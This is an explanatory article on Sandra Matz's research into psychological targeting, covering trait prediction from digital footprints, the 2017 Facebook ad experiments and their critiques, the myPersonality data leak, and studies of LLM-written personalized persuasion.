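# Sandra Matz on psychological targeting and AI-driven personalized persuasion

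## Who is Sandra Matz, and what can personal data reveal about someone?

Sandra Matz is a psychologist at Columbia Business School who studies psychological targeting, which means inferring people's psychological traits from their data and fitting messages to those traits to influence them. Advertisers and political consultants were interested in this well before chatbots. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that write text in response to a prompt, have made the messages cheaper to write. A company that used to pay for two versions of an advertisement can now have one for each customer. Whether this gives the company more influence depends on how much it can know about each customer and how much more persuasive a message is when it fits the person who receives it. Matz has worked on both questions for about a decade.

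Matz's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a psychology degree from Freiburg (2009–2013) that included a visiting year at Cambridge. Michal Kosinski, then a Cambridge doctoral student, was the external supervisor of her Freiburg thesis, "Tell me what you like and I tell you who you are". She completed a Cambridge doctorate in June 2017 on psychological fit in consumption, the match between what people buy and what they are like. She joined Columbia the next month and became an associate professor in 2020. Her best-known work, also from 2017, is a set of advertising experiments that targeted more than 3.5 million Facebook users, according to Columbia Business School. In 2024 she published a study of LLM-written persuasive messages, and in 2025 a book, *Mindmasters*.

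### How researchers infer a trait

Most of this research describes personality by the Big Five: openness to new experience, conscientiousness (dependable and self-disciplined rather than careless), extraversion (outgoing rather than reserved), agreeableness (warm rather than quarrelsome) and neuroticism (anxious rather than calm). Each trait is a scale on which everyone has a score. Researchers guess those scores from digital footprints, the records people leave by using digital services, such as Likes, posts, purchases and phone location. In 2013 Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel estimated Facebook users' race, age, IQ, sexuality, personality, substance use and political views from their Likes alone, according to the University of Cambridge.

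Matz and her co-authors have used much the same method on other digital footprints, including bank records. Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire (2019), in *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending*, worked with a British money-management app that combines data from a customer's bank accounts and credit cards. In May 2017 the app emailed its customers a survey with ten questions on the Big Five (two per trait), three on materialism and one on self-control. The 2,193 people who completed it also agreed to let the researchers match their answers to their transactions. The researchers checked the model's predictions against the survey answers.

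The team then analyzed about two million transactions from one year. The app sorted purchases into 279 categories, and the researchers computed the share of each person's spending that went to each one, so £500 on books out of £30,000 counts the same as £50 out of £3,000. They also grouped shops that tend to appear together in people's spending, such as McDonald's with KFC, or Starbucks with Costa, into 34 topics.

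They used a random forest to link spending to scores. A random forest is made up of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of questions about the data, such as whether a person spends a lot on dining and drinking, and each answer moves the estimate up or down. Each tree is built from a random subset of the people and a random subset of the spending categories, and the forest combines the trees' estimates.

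With more than 300 inputs and about two thousand people, any flexible model will find patterns that are only noise. So the researchers split the participants into ten groups, fitted the model on nine, predicted the scores of the tenth, and repeated this until everyone had a prediction from a model fitted without their data. They report accuracy as the correlation between those predictions and the questionnaire scores.

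A correlation, written r, is 0 when the predictions are useless and 1 when they line up perfectly with the scores. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in scores that the model accounts for, so r = 0.3 means 9%. If predictions and scores follow a joint normal distribution, someone the model places above the median is actually above it with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. At r = 0.3, that is about 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

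The predictions are checked against a survey that measures each trait with only two questions. That is too few to measure a trait well, and agreeableness is measured worst, so some of the prediction error comes from the questionnaire. Correcting for this raises the average correlation for the Big Five from 0.15 to 0.21, which is equivalent to placing about 57% of people on the correct side of the median instead of about 55%.

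### What the main studies found

Matz's group has also predicted things about people besides their traits. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) estimated what Americans earn. *Using machine learning to predict student retention from socio-demographic characteristics* (Matz, Bukow and colleagues, 2023) estimated which students would drop out. Dropping out is a yes-or-no outcome, so that study uses a different measure, the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen student who left a higher risk than a randomly chosen student who stayed. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

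| Study | Data | People | Accuracy on people outside the training data | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone and colleagues | A year of bank and card transactions, UK | 2,193 | Big Five: r = 0.15 on average; materialism: r = 0.33 | Right side of the median about 55% and 61% of the time |
| Matz and colleagues (2019) | Facebook Likes and status updates, US | 2,623 | Income: r = 0.43 | Right side of the median about 64% of the time |
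| Matz and colleagues (2023) | University records and campus-app logs from the first term, US | 50,095 | Dropout: AUC 0.78 on average, 0.88 at best | Ranks a leaver above a stayer 78% of the time |

Most of the links in the spending data are unsurprising. Openness was associated with spending on flights, extraversion with dining and drinking, conscientiousness with savings, and materialism with jewellery. Spending predicted the seven traits with an average correlation of r = 0.19, compared with 0.11 for age and gender alone, though age and gender predicted agreeableness better. In earlier studies, Facebook Likes and posts were considerably better predictors than spending. Gladstone and colleagues suggest this may be because people curate a profile to show who they are, whereas a bank statement also covers rent, groceries and presents for other people. They are cautious here because the studies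 they compare differ in sample and method.

Facebook data predicted people's income at r = 0.43, practically the same as the 0.42 achieved with gender, age, ethnicity, education, industry and the average income of a person's zip code. Combining all of these with personality raised the figure to 0.49. People's posts were much more predictive (r = 0.41) than their Likes (0.27). Higher earners wrote about vacations, flights and the beach, while lower earners wrote more often about themselves and swore more. The figures describe fairly active users, because Matz and colleagues dropped 1,580 respondents who had fewer than ten Likes or fewer than 500 words of posts. Still, a company that has someone's Facebook data but no demographics could use it to predict income about as well as demographics would.

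Matz has also worked in the opposite direction, from known traits to behaviour. She and Gabriella Harari followed 2,350 students, who answered short surveys several times a day for two weeks about where they were and how they felt, Stanford News (2020) reported. Extraverts spent less time at home and more in cafés, bars and friends' houses. People also felt more extraverted in such places, so the influence may run both ways. The students reported their own locations rather than having their phones tracked. In *Personal Echo Chambers* (2021), Matz linked openness to a wider psychological range of interests. She and Oded Netzer, a marketing scholar at Columbia, had already reviewed the use of such data in consumer research in 2017.

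### Groups and single people

A correlation of 0.3 is useful to an advertiser but of little use for judging one applicant. Suppose a company picks the 10% of its customers with the highest predicted extraversion. If predicted and actual scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.3, that group's actual extraversion averages about half a standard deviation above the customer average, which can be profitable across a hundred thousand people. But about three in ten people in the group are less extraverted than the median customer, and the company can't tell which ones.

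Matz and colleagues see a similar limit for income. They consider their model good enough for targeted marketing but too coarse to tell a salary of $70,000 from one of $75,000, as an employer would want to do before making an offer.

The dropout study needs the same care, partly because it reports an AUC of 0.88 as an accuracy of 88%, which is easy to misread as 88 correct predictions in a hundred. Most of the students (45,062) attended a system of 16 community colleges where 10.2% dropped out. The best model there identified 59% of those who left and wrongly flagged 21% of those who stayed. Among a thousand such students, it would flag about 250, of whom about 60 would leave. Three false alarms for every correct one may be acceptable if a flag leads to a friendly call from an adviser, but predictions with that error rate would be a poor basis for refusing someone a loan.

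Matz and Kosinski (2019), in *Using Consumers' Digital Footprints for More Persuasive Mass Communication*, write that digital traces permit "highly personal inferences". The inferences do concern personal matters, but going by these numbers, they are only shifts in probability and become dependable only when averaged over many people.

### Depression and phone location

Testing a model on held-out people guards against patterns peculiar to the individuals in the training data, but the model may still rely on patterns peculiar to the kind of people in the whole sample. The dropout study showed some of this. When Matz and colleagues trained a model at one institution and applied it at another, the average AUC fell to 0.63, and models trained elsewhere did little better than chance on the community colleges.

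Earlier studies, mostly of students, had reported that phone location data could reveal depression, because depressed people move around less and stay at home more. *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* (Müller, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which Matz co-authored, tested this with the same procedure on two samples. Participants spent two weeks using an Android app that logged their location and asked about their symptoms. The team computed 170 measures from the location logs, such as the distance travelled, the number of places visited and the share of time at home. Predictions from these measures reached an AUC of 0.82 among 57 students at one university, but only 0.57 among 5,262 users across the United States. In the national sample, demographic questions alone did slightly better (0.59), and combining location, step counts and demographics raised the AUC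 only to 0.60.

Building a separate model for each kind of person did not help, even though an active day for a 22-year-old in a city differs from one for a 78-year-old in the country. The team tried subgroups defined by age, gender, education, ethnicity, sexual orientation and urban or rural home, and the average AUC was 0.52. Grouping people by how they moved did not help either.

Müller and colleagues think the students were alike in ways that demographics miss. They shared a campus and its routines, so a departure from the routine was informative. In the wider population, a day at home can be a sign of depression, but also of flu, childcare or remote work. The 0.82 may also have been partly luck, because 57 people is a small sample for 170 measures. *How do machine learning models perform in the detection of depression* (2024), a review of studies on undergraduates, lists that result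 and grades the evidence in every study it covers as very low in quality. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions* (2026), a review of monitoring by phone and wearable, still notes limited generalisability in several studies, one of which had 16 participants.

None of this refutes the spending or income results, which come from larger and more varied samples. But an accuracy figure applies only to the population it was measured on, so a company that buys a trait model built on data from another company's customers should expect lower accuracy.

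### The myPersonality dataset

Much of the early research on Facebook data drew on myPersonality, a Facebook quiz app that Stillwell launched in 2007, when he was a student. He meant to share it with 50 friends. Kosinski joined in 2009, and by their account on the *myPersonality Project website*, six million people took one of its questionnaires before the two closed it in 2012. Users received their scores, and about 40% also chose to donate data from their Facebook profiles, first agreeing to a consent statement and then confirming in a Facebook pop-up. Stillwell and Kosinski shared anonymised data with other academics, which led to more than 100 papers.

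Some of Matz's work draws on data from the myPersonality app, though she did not run it. The income study had too few participants to show which of about 855,000 different Likes tend to go together, so the team identified those patterns in the far larger myPersonality sample and applied them to the study's participants. The 2017 advertising experiments used the dataset to find Likes that go with particular traits. The spending, dropout and depression studies used their own data.

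The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used data from a separate quiz app, not from myPersonality. Prichard (2021) recounts in *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical* that the Cambridge researcher Aleksandr Kogan launched the app in 2014, and that it also took data from the friends of those who answered. Stillwell and Kosinski say that myPersonality never recorded friends' data and that they refused Kogan's request to use theirs for the consultancy's work. However, Kogan did have access to myPersonality data for academic projects in 2013 and 2014, and the University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre's *Statement on politics* relies on his formal assurances that none of it went further.

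Fortune (2018) reported that Facebook suspended myPersonality on 7 April 2018 while reviewing apps after the Cambridge Analytica story broke. In May, a *New Scientist* investigation found that outsiders had been able to access the data for four years. An academic with access had put login details in a file for students on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone could find them. According to ITPro's *4 million Facebook users' details 'exposed by Cambridge academics'*, the database held Big Five scores for 3.1 million people; age, gender, location and relationship status for 4.3 million; and 22 million status updates from 150,000. It left out names but kept each person's details linked, so people were fairly easy to identify. VICE News reported that Britain's privacy regulator was also investigating. Stillwell and Kosinski called the GitHub leak the only such breach in nine years and said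 they had closed the account when they learned of it. They had stopped sharing the data that April, citing the burden of running it.

Facebook banned the app in August. Archibong (2018), in *An Update on Our App Investigation*, explained that the app's makers had refused an audit and had shared information with researchers and companies "with only limited protections in place". Facebook said it would notify about four million people, though it had no evidence that the app had accessed their friends' data. Stillwell disputed most of this. Stillwell told Varsity, the Cambridge student newspaper, that there had been no refusal of an audit and that users had given every necessary consent. BBC News' *Facebook bans second Cambridge psychometric quiz app* carried the reply that it was "odd" for Facebook to claim ignorance of research it had long known about. Stillwell and Kosinski also say they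 never shared any user's data for a commercial purpose, which directly contradicts Facebook's account.

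## Do ads matched to personality change what people do?

Knowing people's traits helps an advertiser only if people respond better to messages that fit those traits. Before Matz tested this with ads, she used purchases to test a related idea, psychological fit, which was the subject of her doctorate. Matz, Gladstone and Stillwell (2016) argued in *Money Buys Happiness When Spending Fits Our Personality* that money can make people happier if they spend it on things that suit their personality.

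### Spending that fits the spender

The team analyzed more than 76,000 bank transactions. To measure fit, they needed personality scores for each type of purchase as well as for each customer. The University of Cambridge's *Spending for smiles* lists entertainment and travel among the purchases that scored high on extraversion, and home insurance and accountants' fees among those that scored low. Charities and pets scored high on agreeableness, while traffic fines and gambling scored low. People spent more on products that matched their traits, and those with a closer match were more satisfied with their lives.

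That is only a correlation, and people whose lives are going well may simply be freer to buy what suits them. So the researchers also gave people a voucher for either a bookshop or a bar. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Spending That Fits Personality Can Boost Well-Being*, extraverts were happier than introverts when they had to spend the voucher at a bar, and introverts were happier than extraverts when they had to spend it at a bookshop. The reversal is important because if extraverts were just more cheerful in general, they would have been happier in both places.

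The main dispute was about the size of the effect. Boyce, Daly and colleagues (2017) published a comment titled *Money may buy happiness, but often so little that it doesn't matter*. Matz, Gladstone and Stillwell replied with *In a World of Big Data, Small Effects Can Still Matter*. Both titles could be right, because a gain in satisfaction may be too small for one shopper to notice but could still add up to a large total if a bank nudged millions of customers.

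### The Facebook experiments

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports on three advertising campaigns on Facebook. Advertisers could not target Facebook users by personality, but they could target them by interest, based on what they had Liked. To link Likes to traits, the researchers averaged the questionnaire scores of the myPersonality users who had each Like. Fans of "Stargate" and "Computers" tended to be introverted, for example, and fans of "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. For the first campaign, the researchers considered only Likes that had at least 400 users in the data and whose fans were close to average on the other four traits.

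They then entered the chosen Likes into Facebook's advertising tool, which showed the ads to people who had at least one of them. At the time, the tool could not limit ads to people with a combination of Likes, so they inferred each person's trait from a single Like.

These Likes are a crude measure of extraversion. Fans of the extraverted Likes averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean on extraversion, and fans of the introverted Likes averaged only 0.20 below it. If scores within each audience are normally distributed and as spread out as in the whole sample, about 71% of the "extraverts" were above average in extraversion, but so were about 42% of the "introverts". Matz and colleagues therefore regard their results as a conservative estimate of what targeting could do with better data. That is reasonable if personality caused the results, but Stargate fans differ from other people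 in more than extraversion, and an ad could suit them for some other reason.

The first campaign, for a British beauty retailer, ran for seven days and targeted women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five ads for extraverts and five for introverts, and 38 women confirmed that the two sets came across as intended. The researchers used a 2 × 2 design, in which each audience received both kinds of ad, so they could compare matching and mismatched ads within the same audience. The second campaign, for a crossword app, ran for twelve days in the United States and used the same design with openness as the trait.

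The third campaign, for a bubble-shooter game, had only one audience and no mismatched ad. The company already advertised to women aged 35 and over who were connected to similar games on Facebook. The researchers found from myPersonality data that players of such games were rather introverted, so they wrote a new text offering a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. They compared it with the company's standard text, which promised "intense action".

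| Campaign and audience | Ad | People reached | Clicks | Conversions | Conversions per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, introverted | Introverted (match) | 762,197 | 2,637 | 121 | 15.9 |
| Beauty, introverted | Extraverted | 762,218 | 2,710 | 62 | 8.1 |
| Beauty, extraverted | Extraverted (match) | 814,308 | 2,573 | 117 | 14.4 |
| Beauty, extraverted | Introverted | 791,270 | 2,426 | 90 | 11.4 |
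| Crossword, low openness | Low openness (match) | 18,210 | 296 | 174 | 956 |
| Crossword, low openness | High openness | 8,926 | 112 | 37 | 415 |
| Crossword, high openness | High openness (match) | 29,277 | 427 | 140 | 478 |
| Crossword, high openness | Low openness | 27,763 | 295 | 149 | 537 |
| Game, introverted players | Tailored | 209,480 | 1,537 | 784 | 374 |
| Game, introverted players | Standard | 324,770 | 1,830 | 1,053 | 324 |

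A conversion is the action the advertiser wants, which was a purchase in the beauty campaign and an installation in the other two.

In the beauty campaign, the matched ads led to 238 purchases among 1,576,505 people, and the mismatched ads led to 152 among 1,553,488. The purchase rate was 54% higher with matched ads, at 15.1 per 100,000 people compared with 9.8. That is only about 5 extra purchases per 100,000 people, and more than 99.9% of those who saw a matched ad bought nothing. The difference would still matter to the retailer because, going by the paper's cost figures, it spent about £1,900 on each kind of ad, or about £8 per purchase with matched ads and nearly £13 with mismatched ads.

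Most of this difference came from the introverted audience, where the matching ad sold almost twice as well as the mismatched one. In the extraverted audience, the gap was much smaller and, taken alone, could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1).

The matched and mismatched ads in this campaign had almost the same click rate, but there were 4.6 purchases per hundred clicks on the matched ads and 3.0 on the mismatched ones. So the matched ads did not work by attracting the attention of the people they suited. Perhaps they set up better expectations of the shop, or perhaps different kinds of women saw the two ads.

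In the crossword campaign, matching ads got more clicks, and people who saw one were 1.31 times as likely to install the app. But this came from the low-openness audience. Among people high in openness, the ad written for them did slightly worse than the other one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the game campaign, the installation rate was about 1.15 times as high with the tailored text as with the standard text, or about 50 extra installations per 100,000 people.

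### Facebook chose who saw each ad

In a 2018 letter to the journal, *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson pointed out that the researchers had not randomly assigned people to ads in the beauty campaign. Facebook decided who saw each ad. The paper describes the campaign as a "between-subjects, full-factorial design", which most readers would take to mean random assignment.

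Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, explain how Meta decides which ad to show a user. Each time a user is due to see an ad, the platform runs an auction. The winner depends on how much each advertiser bids and on the predicted likelihood that the user will respond to each ad. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people. This is called divergent delivery, and it means that one ad can appear more persuasive simply because the platform showed it to more receptive people.

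A matching ad could outsell a mismatched one even if the content of an ad made no difference, because the two ads could reach different people. Suppose keen shoppers buy at a rate of 30 per 100,000 and everyone else at 5 per 100,000. If keen shoppers are 40% of the people who see the matching ad but only 20% of those who see the mismatched one, the matching ad will produce 15 purchases per 100,000 people and the mismatched ad 10. That is a ratio of 1.5, about the same as in the beauty campaign.

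Eckles, Gordon and Johnson calculated that biases of 25%, 9% and 5% would be enough to account for the three results. These figures correspond to the lower ends of the paper's 95% confidence intervals, so biases of that size would make each result statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Explaining each estimate in full would take biases of about 54%, 31% and 15%. The critics cited a comparable case in which the bias was about 6%, which would be enough to make the game result statistically indistinguishable from no effect, but not the other two.

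Matz and her co-authors' best argument in reply was that Facebook's optimization would not favour the matching ad in each audience. In the beauty campaign, each audience bought more after seeing the ad matched to its personality. If Facebook had simply found better customers for the introverted ad, that ad would have sold better to both audiences. Facebook could have produced the campaign's result only by finding better customers for the introverted ad among introverts and for the extraverted ad among extraverts.

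Later research makes this more plausible. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, define divergent delivery as an interaction between an ad's content and the type of user. The algorithm is designed to fit ads to users, and it can do so without any information about personality. Suppose it shows the extraverted ad mostly to women who go out a lot. Those women might be the keenest buyers of make-up in the extraverted audience, but not in an audience of Stargate and computer fans. That alone could make each ad look best in its own audience.

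The results held after Matz and her colleagues adjusted for age and, in the crossword campaign, gender. But Braun and Schwartz note that platforms use far more information than this to choose who sees an ad, and advertisers never see most of it. Two groups with the same mix of ages and genders can still differ in how much they shop.

Earlier laboratory studies, which Facebook's algorithm can't affect, also support Matz and colleagues. In one they cite, people said they were more likely to buy a mobile phone when the message suited their personality. But these studies were small and mostly measured what people said they would do, a weakness the Facebook campaigns were meant to fix.

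### How large can the bias be?

Braun and Schwartz ran a recruitment campaign for the City of Detroit in 2018, using Facebook's own tool for experiments. They tested 14 ads, which reached 96,150 people, and gave Facebook the same target audience for each. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw ads for a domestic violence officer, which mostly pictured women, but 47.4% of those who saw ads with a male patrol officer in the foreground. An earlier study, *Discrimination Through Optimization*, had also found that an ad's content and budget skew who sees it, even when the advertiser's targeting is neutral.

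Even if women were twice as likely as men to respond to any ad, a gender gap like Detroit's would bias the comparison by only about 3%. The beauty campaign was aimed only at women, so gender can't explain its result. The concern is that the audiences may also have differed in characteristics that nobody outside Facebook can check.

Burtch and colleagues examined 181,890 A/B tests, which compare two or more versions of a campaign. They could do this because three of the authors are regular employees of Meta, Facebook's parent company, and Burtch works there part-time. For each test, they used 86 measures to compare the people who saw each version, including 72 from the numerical profile that Meta uses to rank ads. In 22% of these comparisons, the groups differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation.

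This was partly because advertisers often gave the versions different audiences or budgets. But the imbalance remained when the researchers looked only at tests that gave each version the same settings. A gap of that size still appeared in 14.4% of comparisons from tests that asked Meta to find people likely to convert, and in about 5% of comparisons from tests that only sought awareness.

These results show that divergent delivery is common, but they don't show how biased the 2017 campaigns were, since imbalance on a measure matters only if that measure predicts buying. The 2017 campaigns may have been more exposed to divergent delivery than these tests, because Meta's A/B tests randomize which version a user is eligible to see, and Matz and colleagues describe no such step. In the low-openness audience of their crossword campaign, the matching ad reached twice as many people as the mismatched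 one, and the cost figures imply that more than twice as much was spent on it.

Adding a control group that sees no ad would show how much each ad sells to the people Facebook picks for it, but would not solve the problem, because Facebook would still pick different people for each ad. Burtch and colleagues suggest giving every version the same budget, audience, schedule and placement, and asking Meta to reach as many people as possible rather than the most likely buyers. They found 20 past tests that came close to this and had well-balanced groups, but they caution that the method does not guarantee balanced groups. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment on the effect of comments under social media ads, followed similar advice and also used a budget large enough to reach nearly everyone in its audience, which gives the algorithm less control over who sees the ads.

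Like Matz and colleagues, many other researchers have called their ad campaigns experiments. In *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 published studies that used such tests and found that most were wrongly presented as randomized experiments.

A company that plans to run the same ads on the same platform may not care why they sell, and in *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) Braun and Schwartz advise such companies to keep using the tools. But the reason matters for the 2017 paper's psychological claim that people are easier to influence when a message fits their personality. The beauty campaign is the best evidence of the three for that claim. Only a fairly large bias of a particular kind could produce its result, so Facebook's choices more likely inflated a real effect than created all of it, though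 the size of the real effect is unknown. The crossword result is weaker evidence, and delivery alone could easily explain the game result.

### Were some of the ads just better?

Byron Sharp, Nicholas Danenberg and Steven Bellman wrote to the journal with a separate objection about the quality of the ads. Sharp, a marketing professor at the University of South Australia, also criticized the study in a 2018 statement from the university, noting that people rarely clicked on the beauty ads and that the highest click rate came from an ad designed for extraverts but shown to introverts.

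Both points are true, but neither weakens the main result much. The ad whose click rate he mentions got 0.36%, compared with 0.35% for the matching ad, and led to the fewest purchases. We also can't tell from a low overall click rate whether matching helped. Sharp makes a stronger point when he says that companies need to know whether the extra sales would cover the cost of a customised system. The study's cost per purchase includes only what the retailer paid for advertising, but a company would also have to pay for research and for designing several sets of ads.

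Matz and her co-authors replied that the effects were robust. The 2 × 2 design helps their case, because an ad that is simply better should do better with both audiences, and neither ad in the beauty campaign did. In the crossword campaign, however, the low-openness ad had the higher installation rate in both audiences, so an advertiser who had to choose one ad should have shown that one to everybody. It was probably the better ad, and matching made its advantage much larger among people low in openness.

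The game campaign lacked that safeguard, so its tailored text may have appealed to introverts because it was calm, or it may just have been a better text that extraverts would have liked too. Further analyses by Matz and colleagues suggest that general appeal was not the whole explanation. But this was the only campaign that used an ordinary ad for comparison. The other two show that a matching ad can beat an ad written for someone else, which is easier than beating a good ad written for everyone.

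Both groups of critics declared ties to Facebook, which had an interest in the matter while the Cambridge Analytica story was in the news. Gordon also co-authored the 2025 study with Meta staff. However, the objection about assignment doesn't depend on trusting these critics. Braun and Schwartz reached the same conclusion from their own campaign, and they are more critical of the platforms than Burtch and colleagues are.

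### Messages that encourage saving

The objection about delivery applies to ads that a platform distributes, but not necessarily to messages that an organisation sends directly to people it already knows. Matz, Gladstone and Farrokhnia (2023), in *Leveraging Psychological Fit to Encourage Saving Behavior*, worked with SaverLife, an American non-profit that helps people on low incomes to save. They sent users who had little in savings messages fitted to their personalities, encouraging them to save another $100 within a month. Users were more likely to reach the goal when the message suited their personality.

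Such a message goes directly to its reader, without an ad auction. If the sender randomly assigns the versions and counts everyone who was sent one, whether or not they opened it, divergent delivery cannot explain a difference in saving. A tailored message can still beat a standard one just by being better written, and only a comparison with messages written for other personalities can separate the effect of matching from the quality of the writing. Saving $100 is also a more meaningful outcome than a click, since $100 is a substantial sum for someone with almost no savings.

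## Can language models automate personalized persuasion?

Personalized persuasion means fitting a persuasive message to its recipient's traits, however those traits are known. The sender has to identify the traits and then write a message that suits them. Algorithms could already infer traits from digital footprints, but people still had to write the messages, as they did for the 2017 Facebook campaigns. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) treats the writing as the remaining bottleneck and tests whether LLMs can do it. In another 2024 study, Matz tested whether LLMs could also identify the traits.

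### Identifying the trait

Models that infer traits from Likes or spending need training on questionnaire answers. Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, tried to skip this training. They selected 1,000 adults from the myPersonality dataset who had completed a 100-question personality test and posted at least 200 status updates. They gave each person's latest 200 updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 20 at a time, and asked the models to rate the person from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait. They made every request three times and averaged the ratings.

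The ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at r = 0.29 on average, enough to place about 59% of people on the correct side of the median. GPT-4 averaged 0.31 and GPT-3.5 averaged 0.27. Much of this accuracy came from the first 20 updates. An earlier model trained specifically on social media text had done somewhat better, at 0.37, but anyone can use the LLMs without surveying people first.

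The models made different errors for men and women. On the questionnaire, women scored higher than men in agreeableness and neuroticism. Both LLMs also rated women as more open, conscientious and extraverted, but missed the difference in neuroticism. Their ratings were further from the questionnaire scores for men than for women on three of the five traits. GPT-3.5 was less accurate for older users on two traits and more accurate on a third, while GPT-4 showed no age gap. However, the correlations between the ratings and the questionnaire scores were about the same within each group, so an advertiser looking for the most extraverted of its male customers would lose little accuracy. An advertiser that compared men with women on the same scale could be misled.

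Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, repeated the test with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 1,214 Italian Facebook users. Even with both models and two years of posts combined, the correlations with users' questionnaire scores ranged from only 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. The questionnaire had two questions per trait, which lowers such correlations. The two models' ratings were much closer to each other (0.58 to 0.83) than to the users' own. Perhaps the ratings reflect the impression that someone's posts give, which isn't always how that person would describe themselves. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

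### Writing the message

In 2019, Matz worked on predicting which marketing images appeal to which people. Such predictions can help a company choose among existing images, but someone still has to make the images. An LLM can write new text for any trait a user names. Matz and colleagues used GPT-3 and ChatGPT 3.5 to write such text and tested it on 1,788 online participants. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the results are an early indication of what LLMs can do.

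The prompts were short, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". In most of the studies, participants rated messages written for different kinds of people and then completed a questionnaire. The researchers then checked whether participants preferred the messages written for people like them. Some studies also measured willingness to pay, the sum a participant says they would spend, as a stand-in for buying.

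| Study | People | Messages | Where fit made a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 120 | iPhone ads for four of the Big Five | Openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, but not agreeableness |
| 1b | 471 | The same ads, with or without a notice about AI | The same three traits, with smaller effects |
| 2 | 192 | Sneaker ads, exercise messages, climate appeals | Two of four traits for sneakers; none for exercise; three of five moral values for climate |
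| 3a | 192 | iPhone ads, rated one at a time | Ratings for openness and extraversion; willingness to pay for extraversion only |
| 3b | 196 | Climate speeches for liberal or conservative values | Ratings and intended donations |
| 3c | 320 | One iPhone ad and one climate speech per person | Ratings, but not willingness to pay or donate |
| 4 | 297 | A personalized and a generic ad for each of two products | Rome trip, but not sneakers |

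Study 4 came closest to what a company might do. The researchers invited back people whose personality scores they already had, and ChatGPT wrote new ads for each of them. Each person's ads targeted whichever of three traits (openness, extraversion or conscientiousness) had the percentile score furthest from 50. Someone at the 40th percentile for openness, the 70th for extraversion and the 15th for conscientiousness would get ads based on conscientiousness, which is 35 points from the middle. Because the 15th percentile is in the bottom third, the prompt for the Rome ad would specify low conscientiousness. One such ad asked, "who cares about schedules and plans?" The researchers had also tried giving ChatGPT the whole profile, but it only wrote a separate sentence for each trait.

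Each participant saw a personalized and a generic ad for a weekend in Rome, in random order. In their first answers, people who saw the personalized ad were willing to pay $117 more than those who saw the generic one, on a scale up to $2,000. This estimate is very imprecise: its 95% confidence interval runs from under $10 to more than $220. When the researchers compared each person's answers to the two ads, the difference was $58. For Nike sneakers, the differences were about $5 and $2, and neither was statistically significant.

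Across all the studies, 30 of 33 effects were in the expected direction and 20 were significant. If matching did nothing, only one or two would likely be significant. But many of the 33 effects come from the same people judging the same messages, so they aren't independent.

Study 3c is a stricter test than most of the others because the researchers registered their plan in advance and showed each participant only one message per topic, so participants couldn't compare versions and guess what the researchers wanted. Ratings were higher when the message fitted the person, but willingness to pay wasn't detectably higher. Matz and colleagues suggest that an effect on behaviour may take a larger sample or repeated messages to show up. None of the seven tests measured an actual purchase or donation.

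The choice of comparison is a bigger problem. Like the beauty and crossword campaigns, studies 1 to 3 had no neutral message, so people may just have disliked the one written for somebody else. Study 4 included generic ads but no mismatched ones, so it can't separate the effect of matching an ad to the reader from the effect of a better ad. In the paper's examples, the generic Rome ad is about 70 words long and the three personalized ones are about 95 to 120, so some readers may have preferred the personalized ads because they were fuller.

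### What does personalization add to a good generic message?

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) included both comparisons in one experiment. Microtargeting means sending different messages to narrow groups or individuals based on their data. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four political issues. Some participants read a message based on their own attributes, such as age, gender and party. Others read one based on the wrong attributes, or a generic one written without personal data. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion relative to a control group.

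| Issue | Wrong attributes | Correct attributes | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.03 | 8.02 | 6.37 |
| China sanctions | 4.21 | 7.29 | 11.94 |
| NATO support | 0.96 | 5.62 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.14 | 0.41 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 3.12 | 4.83 | 6.20 |

On NATO, messages based on the correct attributes beat those based on the wrong ones by almost five points, but the generic message did better than both. A study without the generic message would have found a strong matching effect. On average, the correctly targeted messages did not differ significantly from the incorrectly targeted or generic ones. Using nine attributes was no better than using one.

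Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument on an issue may be much the same for everyone. Another possibility is that GPT-4 wrote for a stereotype of what, say, Democrats believe.

Teeny and Matz replied in a letter to the journal that the question is "when" generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion, not "if". According to Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, the letter argued that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough, and that simple demographics are a poor basis for personalization compared with rich psychological characteristics. Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first argument, noting that participants were only about four percentage points more likely to think that a tailored message, rather than a generic one, would persuade someone somewhat like them. They rejected the second because party, race and age strongly shape political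 attitudes, and because campaigns have such data but rarely have psychological profiles. They also denied having claimed that personalization can't work.

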